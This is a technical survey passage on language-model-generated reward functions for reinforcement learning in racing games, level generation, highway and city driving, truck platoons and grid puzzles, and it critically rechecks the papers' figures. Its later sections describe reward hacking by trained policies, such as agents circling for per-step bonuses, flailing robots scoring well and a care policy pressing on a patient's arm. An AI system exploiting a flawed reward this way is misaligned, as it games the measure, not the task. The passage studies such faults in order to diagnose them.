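To test the filter, the researchers pooled the 400 choices from all ten runs of the system. They calculated coefficients from samples of different sizes and checked how well these predicted which of two policies the judge would prefer after training. This test showed that the filter needs about 100 choices, as mentioned earlier. During a run, it had no choices to work with in the first round and only 30 in the fourth.

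A small sample of the judge's choices is too noisy to compare reward functions reliably. Suppose one reward function would agree with the judge 70% of the time in the long run and another 60%. The worse function would score at least as well as the better one about 40% of the time with 10 independent choices, and about 8% of the time with 100. The ten choices in a real round give less information than ten independent ones because they all involve the same five policies. The filter also treats the judge's mistakes as correct answers.

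The candidates are also hard to tell apart because they differ mainly in their weights. When Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights of the other generated functions to match one of their best reward functions as closely as possible, the average correlation was nearly 1. Better weights might therefore be enough to repair a poor reward function. The researchers tried this on two weak ones. The first produced a better agent, but the agent trained with the second gained places while colliding with other cars more often.

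### Tuning the weights for a racing game

Afonso and colleagues use a language model only to set the weights in a reward function designed by people. The function, for a racing game, has four fixed components: speed, a penalty for leaving the track, position across the road, and alignment with the track. OpenAI's o3 model receives a description of each component and a goal in ordinary language, and returns four weights. After training, o3 receives a summary of results such as the success rate and average speed, and suggests new weights. A designer who wants a car to keep to the left can use the component for position across the road.

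The goal in the experiment was to complete laps as fast as possible without leaving the track. A human expert worked under the same conditions, with text summaries and no video. According to the abstract, the model's success rate rose from 9% to 74% after one revision, and Nair and Karim repeat these figures, but the starting rate in the detailed results is 12.4%.

| Weights | Success, language model | Success, human expert |
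|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| After 1 revision | 73.6% | 13.6% |
| After 2 revisions | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| After 3 revisions | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| After 4 revisions | 76.8% | 93.6% |
| After 5 revisions | 80.4% | 26.0% |

The model found usable weights much sooner, but the expert reached a higher success rate. Their successful laps were almost equally fast, averaging 855 and 850 steps in their best attempts.

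The expert's last revision raised the penalty for leaving the track from 50 to 100, according to a printed prompt that contains these results. More than half of the attempts then ran out of time, probably because driving slowly or not at all had become safer. Anyone using the method would keep the weights from before this revision, so the fair comparison is 93.6% against 80.4%.

The model's later gains are uncertain. Each figure is an average over five random seeds, with 50 test attempts per seed. The expert's results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points for the 66.0% figure. If the model's results varied as much, the rise from 73.6% to 80.4% could easily be due to chance. The large jump after the first revision is more convincing, though it comes from a single search on a single track.

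### Other styles, and tactics that change during play

The Gran Turismo system can also produce new driving styles when the task sentence is changed. Ma and colleagues asked for one agent that races in reverse and another that drifts, or slides sideways through corners, as much as possible. Human evaluation indicated that one run was enough for each. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the agents are optimal. No earlier reinforcement learning agent had attempted either style in the game, so there was no expert-written reward to compare with.

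A reward function fixes the style before the game is released. Nair and Karim tried to change tactics during play instead. In their combat game, five enemies share one policy, which was trained with hand-written reward shaping to use four tactics. Every five seconds during a fight, Mistral 7B, a small language model, receives the game state and chooses a tactic for the whole group.

Against an opponent that changed its own tactics, the group won 24% of the time, compared with 11% for a policy trained without the tactics. Against an aggressive opponent, the language model made the group worse. The model chose to surround the opponent in 83.8% of 2,430 decisions, whatever the opponent was doing, so the higher win rate may come more from that tactic than from adapting to the opponent. A larger model might choose more flexibly, but it would need more computing power while the game is running.

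### Rewards for generating levels

Generated rewards can also train an agent that builds levels instead of playing them. *PCGRLLM* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent that passes over a dungeon map of 16 by 16 tiles and decides what to place on each tile. The reward function scores the map. The task text is a very short story in which the player must fetch a key and escape through a door, meeting bats on the way. A second version adds spiders.

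GPT-4o writes the reward function and then adjusts its scale based on the rewards that random actions would earn. This adjustment is called self-alignment, but it differs from the robotics method of the same name. After training, GPT-4o examines the finished maps and suggests one change to the reward function. Each search consists of six such rounds. A separate program measures accuracy by tracing the player's route and checking which monsters are nearby.

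| Setup | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 0.031 | 0.251 |
| Self-alignment only | 0.045 | 0.289 |
| Feedback only | 0.187 | 0.260 |
| Both | 0.110 | 0.406 |

The abstract reports improvements of 415% and 40%. The first should be about 315%, because 0.187 is 4.15 times the 0.045 it is compared with. The second, from 0.289 to 0.406, is correct. The percentages also obscure how low the accuracy is, as the best average in the table is only 0.406.

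The accuracy scale is unclear. The printed formula defines accuracy as the share of the three monster types (bats, spiders and scorpions) that the map handles correctly. A map with no monsters would then score 2/3 for the first story and 1/3 for the second, for an average of 0.5, which is higher than every result in the table. Baek and colleagues may have scored maps without a playable route as 0, but their description of the measure does not include such a rule.

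One printed reward function shows how the generated code can fail to match the story. It gives 5 points each for having at least one bat, at least one spider and at least one scorpion. Neither story mentions scorpions, and the prompt asks for as few other monsters as possible.

Baek and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could replace the accuracy program in deciding which reward functions to revise. Revision raised average accuracy from 0.030 to 0.203 when the program decided, but lowered it from 0.084 to 0.044 when GPT-4o did.

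This contrasts with Gran Turismo, where a model's choices came close to human agreement. One likely reason is that the model in PCGRLLM had to give each result a score between 0 and 1, whereas the Gran Turismo judge only had to choose the better of two agents. Ma and colleagues found it important to show the model both clips together, because a description can contain errors and still identify the better driver.

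## Driving: highways, city streets and platoons

Ordinary driving has no built-in score like the finishing order of a race. A good driver avoids crashing, wasting time, jolting the passengers and forcing other cars to brake. These aims often conflict. Leaving a gap for a merging car delays the driver by a few seconds, and braking hard may prevent a crash but jolts the passengers.

### Why driving is hard to score

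Suppose a car is following a slow lorry and has 20 decisions left in its run. It earns 0.1 per decision for staying in the right-hand lane, or 0.4 per decision if it overtakes and drives fast. Staying in lane therefore earns 2 in total, and a safe overtake earns 8. A crash ends the run and brings a penalty of C. Ignoring discounting, overtaking has the higher expected reward as long as the risk of a crash is below 6 / (8 + C).

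| Crash penalty | Risk of a crash that the car will accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 100 | 5.6% |
| 6,000 | 0.1% |

A crash penalty of 1 produces a reckless driver, even though it is larger than the rewards of 0.1 and 0.4. With a penalty of 6,000, the car may learn not to move, because an untrained car crashes constantly and the penalty outweighs everything else it could learn from. Something similar probably happened in the racing game from Electronic Arts, where doubling the penalty for leaving the track made many attempts run out of time.

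Comfort and courtesy are even harder to express as a formula. A passenger notices a nervous or inconsiderate driver within minutes, but would struggle to define comfort or courtesy. Hazra and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell". Some researchers therefore measure only what is easy to count, such as crashes, while others ask people to watch the car and judge how it drives.

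### Highway driving: 40 decisions without a crash

Han and colleagues took the first approach with Highway-env, the simulator of cars on a multi-lane road, using a method close to Eureka's. They trained each policy for 20,000 steps and tested the policies in three traffic settings, with 100 scenarios in each. On average, the generated rewards led to a success rate 22% higher than the human-written baseline.

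It is unclear from the abstract whether this gain is relative or in percentage points. From a baseline of 50%, a relative gain would give 61% and a gain in percentage points would give 72%. With 300 test scenarios, even the smaller gain would probably not be due to a lucky choice of scenarios. Luck in training could still explain part of it, since 20,000 steps is only 500 full runs of 40 decisions. With so little training, a reward function can also win because the policy learns from it quickly, and the baseline might have caught up if training had continued.

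A test counted as a success if the car made 40 decisions without a collision, which takes 40 seconds at the simulator's default rate of one decision per second. The task text also asked for high speed and a preference for the right side of the road, but neither affects this measure. A car that slows down and follows the nearest lorry succeeds, and so does one that tailgates or cuts in front of others without a collision. The 22% is therefore evidence of fewer crashes over short distances, but not of better driving in the other respects the model was asked to reward.

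The same team later developed AutoReward, which adds steps to help the language model analyse the simulator's code and the structure of the task. Another group has since tested AutoReward in city traffic, with mixed results, described below.

### REvolve: a population of reward functions

Hazra and colleagues took the second approach in REvolve and let people judge the driving. The car drives through a residential area in AirSim with parked cars, moving cars and animals, and has to keep going for 1,000 steps without crashing.

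REvolve also keeps a population of candidate reward functions, whereas Eureka builds each round on the single best one. Hazra and colleagues criticise Eureka's approach as a greedy search that can settle too early on one idea.

1. GPT-4 Turbo writes 16 reward functions, and the system trains a policy on each. It distributes them at random among 13 separate groups, called islands.
2. To create a new function, the system picks an island, favouring those with high average scores, and then picks parents from it, again favouring high scores.
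3. Half the time GPT-4 mutates one parent by changing a single component. Otherwise it performs a crossover, which combines components from two parents.
4. The system trains a policy on each of the 16 new functions, and people compare the results on video.
5. A new function joins its island only if it scores at least as well as the island's average. From time to time, functions migrate between islands.

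Seven generations of 16 reward functions produce 112 trained policies. The islands are supposed to preserve different ideas, but 13 islands are a lot for 16 functions. If the placement is random, about eight islands start with fewer than the two functions needed for a crossover. Migration and later generations presumably add functions to these islands.

In one printed example of a crossover, the first parent subtracts 1 for a collision and the second subtracts 100. The child takes the larger penalty from the second parent and the formula for keeping a safe distance from the first. All these functions limit the total reward to between −1 and 1, so the penalty of 100 can't push it below −1. The larger penalty still matters because, under the first parent's rule, a car that hits something at exactly the right speed earns about 1 for its speed and loses 1 for the collision, so its reward for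 that step is about 0 rather than −1.

In each generation, ten people each compared 20 pairs of clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds, which makes 200 comparisons per generation and 1,400 in a full search. The comparisons also included policies from earlier generations. Elo ratings turned the choices into scores. The raters also ticked boxes for what was good or bad about the driving, and a template turned the ticks into a sentence for GPT-4.

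One such sentence praised collision avoidance, lane keeping, speed and turns, and criticised only the steering. GPT-4 then edited the smooth-steering component, which depends on s, the standard deviation of the last four steering values. It changed the component from exp(−T × s/0.1), where T is the temperature, to exp(−T × (s/0.1)²). The table shows both versions at T = 1.

| Variation in steering, s | Old bonus | New bonus |
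|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The reward function now penalizes small steering corrections less and swerving more, which matches the change GPT-4 described beforehand. A rater can tick "smooth steering" without knowing that these penalties exist.

### How well REvolve's cars drove

Hazra and colleagues tuned the weights of the four components in the human-written baseline and list 17 combinations. These combinations scored between 0.26 and 0.65 on an automatic fitness measure, with equal weights scoring 0.60. REvolve's best reward function scored 0.84, and a version of REvolve that used the fitness measure instead of human raters to guide its search reached 0.81.

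A new group of people then compared clips from all the methods and from an expert human driving in the simulator. The comparison included two versions of Eureka, one with human feedback and one with its usual automatic feedback.

| Driver | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Human | 1,586 |
| REvolve | 1,575 |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1,529 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1,499 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1,411 |
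| Human-written reward | 1,397 |

Taken literally, the ratings imply that people would prefer the human driver to REvolve 52% of the time, and REvolve to Eureka with human feedback 61% of the time. The near tie with a human is impressive, but raters watched clips of only half a minute. That is long enough to judge steering and speed, but raters will rarely see a mistake that a driver makes once an hour.

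Human feedback helped less in driving than in the two other tasks Hazra and colleagues tried. It raised a running humanoid's average speed from 4.71 to 5.67 and the fitness of a robot hand opening a door from 0.64 to 0.81. The researchers point out that the automatic measure for driving already covers collisions, speed and position. The difference between 0.81 and 0.84 in driving may also be due to chance, since there were only two searches per method. Each generation took about 50 hours on 16 A100 graphics processors, so a search lasted about two weeks, and a third would have been expensive.

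Hazra and colleagues also used the best reward functions to train new policies in two other AirSim environments. The first has a different landscape and marked lanes. The second has more traffic, with several cars manoeuvring.

| Reward | New landscape: fitness | Steps out of 1,500 | Heavier traffic: fitness | Steps out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.71 | 710 | 0.48 | 71 |
| Eureka | 0.73 | 759 | 0.57 | 99 |
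| REvolve | 0.86 | 1,146 | 0.68 | 135 |

REvolve led in both. But in heavier traffic its cars lasted only 135 steps on average, while the human driver completed all 1,000. Their fitness scores were much closer, at 0.68 and 0.75. The measure rewards the right speed and a position near the route at each step, gives −1 for a collision, and appears to average these values over the run. If so, a car that scores 0.69 per step for 134 steps and then crashes still averages 0.68. Hazra and colleagues think the policy sometimes fails to detect oncoming cars in the camera images, which a better reward function would not fix.

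### The winning reward function

The code that scored 0.84 is also odd, because it should reward speeds between 9 and 10.5 m/s but does the reverse as printed. Its speed component is 0.24 at 9.75 m/s, the middle of the range, and 1.76 at 8 m/s. The paper may have left out a minus sign, since adding one swaps the two values.

Even the corrected version has a problem, because the code limits the total reward to 1. Between 9 and 10.5 m/s, the speed component alone would exceed 1.5. The components for staying near the centre of the road and steering smoothly can only add to that, so they have no effect at these speeds. In both versions, the car gets the full reward at some speeds wherever it is on the road and however it steers.

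The policy still learned to drive well, probably because crashing ends the run. At a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a car that keeps going can earn a discounted total of about 100, so training favors staying on the road. The people watching the videos chose the policy for how it drove and never had to check whether its reward function made sense.

### Scoring the driving without code

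A language model can also evaluate the traffic situation itself. In *Human-centric Reward Optimization for Reinforcement Learning-based Automated Driving using Large Language Models* (2024), the model receives an instruction and a running description of the scene and helps to generate the reward. The resulting agents drove more like people and performed better. However, the wording of the prompt had a large effect on how they drove, which is undesirable in a car.

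Vague goals cause some of this trouble. A model can easily recognise a collision, but it has little basis for judging how well a scene matches the phrase "drive safely". One workaround is to describe what the car should avoid and reward it for staying far from that.

In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), Peng, Xie and colleagues also point to the cost of calling a model so often. REvolve trained 112 driving policies for 500,000 steps each, so having a model score every step would have taken 56 million judgements.

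### Orchestrate-Generate-Reflect: rewards and lessons together

Peng and colleagues let the model write the reward function and choose the curriculum, the order in which the car meets harder traffic. Their framework, OGR, divides the work among several copies of GPT-4o. One copy, the orchestrator, sets a goal for each of five training stages. Other copies analyse that goal, write the reward code and pick the traffic density and the speed of the other cars. The system trains on five pairs of reward and curriculum in parallel. Another copy then scores video clips of the results, and a further copy uses those scores and the success and collision rates to choose the pair that the next stage builds on.

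Splitting the training into stages is a sensible way to handle conflicting aims, because the reward doesn't have to balance all of them at once. In the first stage the road is nearly empty, so the model's suggested reward focused on keeping in lane, driving smoothly and reaching the destination, with 80 to 100 for arriving and at most 0.05 per step for progress. Collision avoidance could wait until there was more traffic.

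If the model requests a variable that the code does not provide, OGR passes the request to a person, who decides whether to add it. Most systems would treat this as an error and discard the function.

The main test was overtaking on a multi-lane road in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. Peng and colleagues compared OGR with several other methods, including *LearningFlow* (2025), an earlier system by Peng, Wang and colleagues. In LearningFlow, language models also generate rewards and curricula, but separately and without video. Each policy had 100 attempts in dense traffic.

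| Method | Success in dense traffic |
|---|---|
| AutoReward, first reward function | 48% |
| Human-written reward | 62% |
| AutoReward, after five revisions | 70% |
| Human-written curriculum | 77% |
| LearningFlow | 85% |
| OGR without the orchestrator | 89% |
| OGR | 93% |

Revision clearly helped AutoReward, which started well below the human-written reward. Its final lead of 8 percentage points is less certain, since a gap that large between two sets of 100 attempts would arise by chance about one time in four. A curriculum written by a person, with no language model, did better than AutoReward's revised rewards. Much of the success of LearningFlow and OGR may therefore come from the order of the lessons, and the comparison cannot separate this from the quality of their reward code.

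Chance could also explain the 4 points that the orchestrator added, but not OGR's lead over the human-written reward. However, OGR may have had more training. All policies trained for up to 5,000 episodes, but OGR ran five branches at every stage and kept the best.

The results after each stage show how the car improved in dense traffic:

| Stage | Success | Collision | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
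| 1 | 45% | 31% | 24% |
| 2 | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| 3 | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| 5 | 93% | 7% | 0% |

Up to the third stage, the success rate rose almost entirely because fewer cars drove too slowly. The collision rate hardly changed until the fourth stage, when it fell quickly. The success rate rose steadily throughout, so an engineer who looked only at that figure would have missed that the cars had become hardly any safer in the first three stages.

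Peng and colleagues also trained OGR's cars for other situations, changing only the description of the task. In dense traffic, the cars succeeded in 94% of merges from a ramp and, at junctions without traffic lights, in 90% of left turns, 91% of straight crossings and 99% of right turns. All the failures were collisions, so one left turn in ten ended in a crash, which is far too many for real driving.

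### Truck platoons

In a platoon, several trucks drive close behind one another to save fuel. Wei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model*, generated rewards for scheduling platoons. Their simulation has 100 trucks travelling between 41 cities in the Yangtze River Delta. The policy decides how long a truck waits at a hub, how fast it drives (60, 75 or 90 km/h), or both, so that trucks going the same way can meet.

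The work covers six scenarios. In three, the score is the distance covered in platoons. In the other three, it is the share of the distance covered in platoons minus the relative delay. Both scores are easy to calculate, so the search needs no human judge.

GPT-4o first answers a series of questions about the simulator's code, such as when trucks count as a platoon. Adding this step raised the share of reward functions that ran without errors from 90.8% to 99.3%, out of 600 in each case. The model then writes four candidates, and in each later round it edits the best one in four ways: it adds a component, simplifies the function, changes the weights or starts again with a different idea. Wei and colleagues also discard candidates whose training curves never settled, because a brief peak can make a poor reward function look best.

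| Aim | Trucks control | Human-written | Eureka | New framework | Change from human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon distance | Waiting | 15,324 | 14,451 | 17,314 | +13.0% |
| Platoon distance | Speed | 11,018 | 10,594 | 10,656 | −3.3% |
| Platoon distance | Both | 11,115 | 10,009 | 11,904 | +7.1% |
| Distance and delay | Waiting | 0.610 | 0.715 | 0.716 | +17.4% |
| Distance and delay | Speed | 0.380 | 0.384 | 0.435 | +14.6% |
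| Distance and delay | Both | 0.399 | 0.437 | 0.483 | +21.0% |

The paper reports an average improvement of 10%, but for five of the six scenarios it divides the difference by the new framework's score instead of the human one. The last column divides by the human score in all six, which gives an average of 11.6%.

The gains were larger when the trucks had to balance two aims. Wei and colleagues think people find it hard to choose the weights in such cases, which fits the example of the car and the lorry. Eureka's rewards also beat the human-written ones in all three of these scenarios, so the advantage does not depend on the new framework.

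The scenario that the framework lost shows how an unwarranted assumption can get into the code. The task text stated that delay did not matter, but the best of the first reward functions included a term for time. The next round removed it. Two rounds of adjusting the weights made the results slightly worse, and the last round returned to the earlier function and added a reward for staying in a platoon.

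The table also shows that, with all three methods, trucks that control both waiting and speed did much worse than trucks that can only wait. They should be able to do at least as well, since they could simply leave their speed unchanged, but the larger choice of actions is presumably harder to learn.

### Rewards that make traffic dangerous

Generated rewards can also help test a car that has already been trained. In AED, Qiu and colleagues keep the car's driving policy fixed and train the cars around it to cause accidents. They count only accidents for which the tested policy is responsible, because the other cars could easily ram the tested car, which would reveal nothing about its driving.

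GPT-4o describes a type of accident, explains when the tested car would be to blame and writes six reward functions for that type. A person then uses videos and measurements to choose the best. One of the chosen functions checks that the tested car was changing to the left lane before the collision, limits how sharply the surrounding cars may steer and accelerate, and then determines who was at fault.

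In a test with three surrounding cars, this reward function led to the intended accident in 37% of runs, and in 62% the accident was not the tested policy's fault. Qiu and colleagues therefore trained a neural network as a second reward, to give higher scores to accidents of the intended type. With both rewards, the rate rose to 89%.

The full experiment tested three driving policies in Highway-env, with two or three surrounding cars. The table gives the average share of runs that ended in each type of accident with the tested policy at fault.

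| Road and accident | Human-written reward | Generated reward | Generated reward and neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, left lane change | 51% | 83% | 96% |
| Highway, right lane change | 14% | 74% | 79% |
| Highway, rear-end | 1% | 50% | 65% |
| Roundabout, left lane change | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| Roundabout, right lane change | 9% | 9% | 12% |
| Roundabout, rear-end | 7% | 7% | 11% |

The comparison is unfair to the human-written reward, because it is a single function that aims at accidents in general, while each generated function aims at one type. Across the three types combined, the human-written reward exposed a fault in about 66% of highway runs and 18% of roundabout runs. The roundabout figure is higher than any single generated reward achieved. AED's main strength is the variety of faults it finds. The human-written reward kept finding the same one or two weaknesses, and a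 safety engineer also needs to know about the rear-end collisions.

### A revision that cost progress

In *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Azarafza, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues (August 2026) used GPT-5.2 to improve the reward for a controller that steers through curves in CARLA. They first trained the controller for 1,000 episodes without help from a language model, using a reward that penalised abrupt steering and leaving the centre of the lane. GPT-5.2 then read summaries of the recorded drives, looked for patterns in the failures and recommended changes. A person checked its recommendations before each new round of training.

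The first revision improved some steering measures, but the car made less progress. This may be because penalties for poor steering add up as the car drives, so a policy can reduce them by covering less ground. The next two revisions adjusted the scale of the reward and the penalties. Performance fluctuated during training for all four versions, but the third revision ended with the best balance of lane keeping, steady steering and progress.

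Azarafza and colleagues rely on a separate program for safety, rather than on the reward. The trained controller drives without GPT-5.2, and the safety program, which has about 100 rules, can override it, for example by braking when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away. With such a program, a flaw in the reward is more likely to make the car slow or jerky than dangerous.

### From the simulator to the road

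None of the driving figures above comes from a real road vehicle. Even the expert human in the REvolve comparison drove in a simulator. Peng and colleagues also ran OGR on physical hardware and took the result as a sign that the framework is practical, but their success rates all come from CARLA. Hazra and colleagues leave transfer to real cars for future work, and suggest following the example of the robot that learned to balance on a yoga ball in simulation.

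OGR's policy receives the position, speed and heading of nearby vehicles as numbers, which a real car would have to work out from its sensors. REvolve's policy instead drives from camera images and a few readings from the car itself.

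## How generated rewards go wrong

Many of the reward functions in the earlier sections contained a fault, although some of these still trained a good policy. The faults fall into four groups, each needing a different repair. The code may run but compute the wrong thing, the agent may be able to earn reward from one component without doing the task, one component may be so large that another has little effect, or the fitness measure itself may be wrong.

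### Code that runs but means the wrong thing

A language model can write valid code that misuses a variable. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid puzzles. The agent has seven numbered actions, of which 0 turns it left, 1 turns it right and 2 moves it forward. Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote most of the reward functions, sometimes got the numbering wrong or used fields that the interface did not document. With the wrong numbering, a bonus meant for moving forward could go to an agent that turns on the spot.

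These mistakes came largely from a short prompt. When Wang and colleagues fully described every action and field, none of the functions they evaluated used an undocumented field or an invalid action number. An automatic check can catch these errors, but it cannot detect a wrong formula that uses valid variables, such as Eureka's spin penalty that shrank as the object spun faster.

Repairs can also introduce faults. Sun and colleagues point out that a model given an error message may change the reward's logic to get rid of the error.

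### Reward for staying near the goal

Suppose a robot has to drive to a charging dock. At each step, its reward is 1 minus its distance from the dock in metres. Docking earns a reward of 10 and ends the run. If the robot is 10 cm away with 90 steps left, it can dock at once for 10 or stay where it is and collect 0.9 at every step, for a total of 81.

| Discount factor | Docking now | Waiting for 90 steps |
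|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 81 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 53.6 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4.5 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy is to wait beside the dock until time runs out. With a factor of 0.8, the best policy is to dock, because later rewards count for little. Raising the docking bonus to 60 would solve the problem in this example, but not with 200 steps left, because waiting would then be worth 78. Rewarding the reduction in distance to the dock, as in potential-based shaping, is safer.

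Wang and colleagues observed a fault they call reward flooding in DoorKey, a puzzle in which the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. MiniGrid gives at most 1 for reaching the goal, so 50 steps forward earned as much reward as solving the puzzle. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. The Minecraft agent that paced back and forth, and later looked away from lava, exploited its reward in a similar way.

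### Components that drown each other

Training uses only the sum of the components, so a component has an effect only if it can outweigh changes in the others. Suppose a running robot gets up to 10 for speed and up to 0.1 for smooth movement. If it has to slow down by 2% to run smoothly, it loses 0.2 for speed and gains at most 0.1 for smoothness, so the best policy is to keep jerking. An engineer who sees the smoothness component in the code may still be reassured.

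*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* gives some idea of how hard it is to set weights. Eleven practitioners tuned eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. They had a description and pseudocode for each reward component, and 15 pairs of video clips with an expert's preferences. After each change, they could check the total reward their weights gave each clip.

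Five participants worked with only this information, and policies trained on their final weights landed on the pad 20% of the time. The standard error was also 20 percentage points, as it would be if one participant's policy always landed on the pad and the other four never did. The other six participants also received the trajectory alignment coefficient, the measure of agreement with human preferences described in the section on video games. Their policies landed on the pad 63% of the time, though both groups were small. Even with the coefficient, participants changed their weights 44 times on average.

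### A fitness measure that selects for the error

A wrong fitness measure does more damage in a large search than in a small one. Suppose one policy in 50 exploits a fault in the measure and gets the top score. A designer who trains a single policy has a 2% chance of getting one that exploits the fault. A search over 80 candidates has an 80% chance of producing at least one such policy, and will then select it.

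*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found such faults in established benchmarks. Two of its authors watched videos of trained policies and rated whether each one completed the task and whether it did so naturally. On the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and the videos showed robots flailing.

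To find out whether the training or the measure was at fault, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable score. The measure was therefore at fault, and improving the reward code or the search would not have fixed it.

In Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks, a policy that had to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons. That is about the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The policy did poorly on Assistax's separate reward for human preferences, which the search for a reward function had not used.

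The raters' judgements of task completion correlated at 0.78 with benchmark scores on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on Assistax and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. Part of that gap may arise because raters can't judge contact force from a video. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only two raters, both involved in the project, but few people would call the flailing robots natural. The driving test that counted only collisions has a milder form of the same problem.

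### Diagnosing the fault and asking for a repair

Wang and colleagues treat reward design as debugging. In their method, the language model writes one reward function, and PPO, a standard algorithm, trains a policy on it in a short trial of 500 episodes. A program then applies three rules.

- If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the program warns of possible reward hacking.
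- If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, it warns that the added reward may be too weak.
- If the success rate has stopped rising after more than 1,000 episodes, it warns of a plateau. This rule never applied in the main grid tests, because the trials were too short.

The model receives its old code, the results, any warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes, and then revises the function. It can do this up to three times before a full training run of 3,000 episodes.

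In one DoorKey example, the first reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. The last component rewarded the agent for keeping the key instead of using it, and the policy succeeded in 29% of trial episodes. The first revision removed that component and rewarded exploration, which raised the success rate to 67%. The second increased the one-time bonuses, and the rate rose to 78%. The final version dropped the exploration bonuses and penalised standing still for more than 60 steps. After full training, its policy succeeded 99% of the time.

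The main test covered nine grid puzzles, two tasks where a robot arm reaches for a target, and two tasks where a simulated animal or robot runs or hops. The table shows average success rates over ten runs, each with its own generated reward function.

| Task | Sparse reward only | First attempt | Refined | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5×5 grid | 100% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
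| KeyCorridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| UnlockPickup | 0% | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| ObstructedMaze | 1% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| LavaGap | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| FourRooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |
| Reacher (arm) | 65% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| FetchReach (arm) | 7% | 8% | 13% | 8% |

Success on two other puzzles stayed below 1% with every method. Refinement helped most on the larger DoorKey grid and KeyCorridor, where the agent has clear intermediate steps to complete. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no added reward. Even the human-written function lowered success on FourRooms from 27% to 18%.

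When Wang and colleagues trained five policies on each of five reward functions the model had written for the larger DoorKey grid, the choice of function accounted for about 96% of the variation in results. For the hopping robot it accounted for only 7%, so better reward code could not have helped much there.

### Where refinement did not help

Further tests weaken the case for the warnings. The table compares three kinds of feedback, each including everything in the row above it.

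| Feedback to the model | DoorKey, 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward | 69% | 12% |
| Fixed list of common mistakes | 88% | 71% |
| Warnings about this function | 98% | 87% |

The list, which is the same for every reward function, accounts for much of the improvement, and the extra gain from the warnings could be chance. The KeyCorridor result is also unstable. Four smaller repeats of the full method, with three to five runs each, averaged 71%, 55%, 53% and 40%.

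Wang and colleagues ran a stricter test with three language models. The first attempt had the same full description of the interface and advice on mistakes as the refined version.

| Model | DoorKey, first attempt | DoorKey, refined | KeyCorridor, first attempt | KeyCorridor, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
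| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The most convincing difference is for Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where refinement improved four runs and left six unchanged. If refinement made no difference, all four changes would still be in the same direction one time in eight. Ten runs are too few to rule out a real benefit, but a good prompt seems to achieve most of what the repair loop was meant to do.

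A small search did about as well as the repairs. It used Haiku to write two functions, revised the better one twice without warnings and kept the best of the four. Its policies averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for refinement with the same number of model calls and training episodes.

The warnings did harm on the running and hopping tasks. These tasks have no success signal, so the program recorded a success rate of zero, while a typical total reward for the running task was about 2,000. The first rule therefore triggered a reward-hacking warning in every round, and the model removed components that had been working. With equal training, the hopping robot averaged 525 after refinement and 882 with the simulator's standard reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one based on the trend in reward, which stopped the false alarms but did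 not clearly improve the policies.

### People make many of the same mistakes

Human designers also write faulty rewards. In Booth and colleagues' grid world, just over half of the experts' functions failed in some layouts. Most of these failed only when food and water were in opposite corners. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of all the functions had a best policy that did the task properly.

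Booth and colleagues also found that people fit their rewards to one learning algorithm. One reward function gives 0.1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. The agent spent about 24% of its training time without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 3% when it was 0.99. This can happen because the same reward can favour opposite behaviour at two discount factors, as in the charging dock example.

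Of the 22 experts whose rewards could be assessed for overfitting, 15 submitted a function that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did clearly worse than one they had already tried. This definition of overfitting is broad, because the submitted function might still be better with the other two algorithms. In one of the extreme cases, an expert tried a function that gave about 138,000 steps without hunger during training with one algorithm, then submitted another that gave about 1,000.

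Automatic searches are prone to the same problem, because they usually rank candidates with a single algorithm and one set of training settings. An engineer who changes either should probably repeat the search, or at least retrain several of the best candidates.

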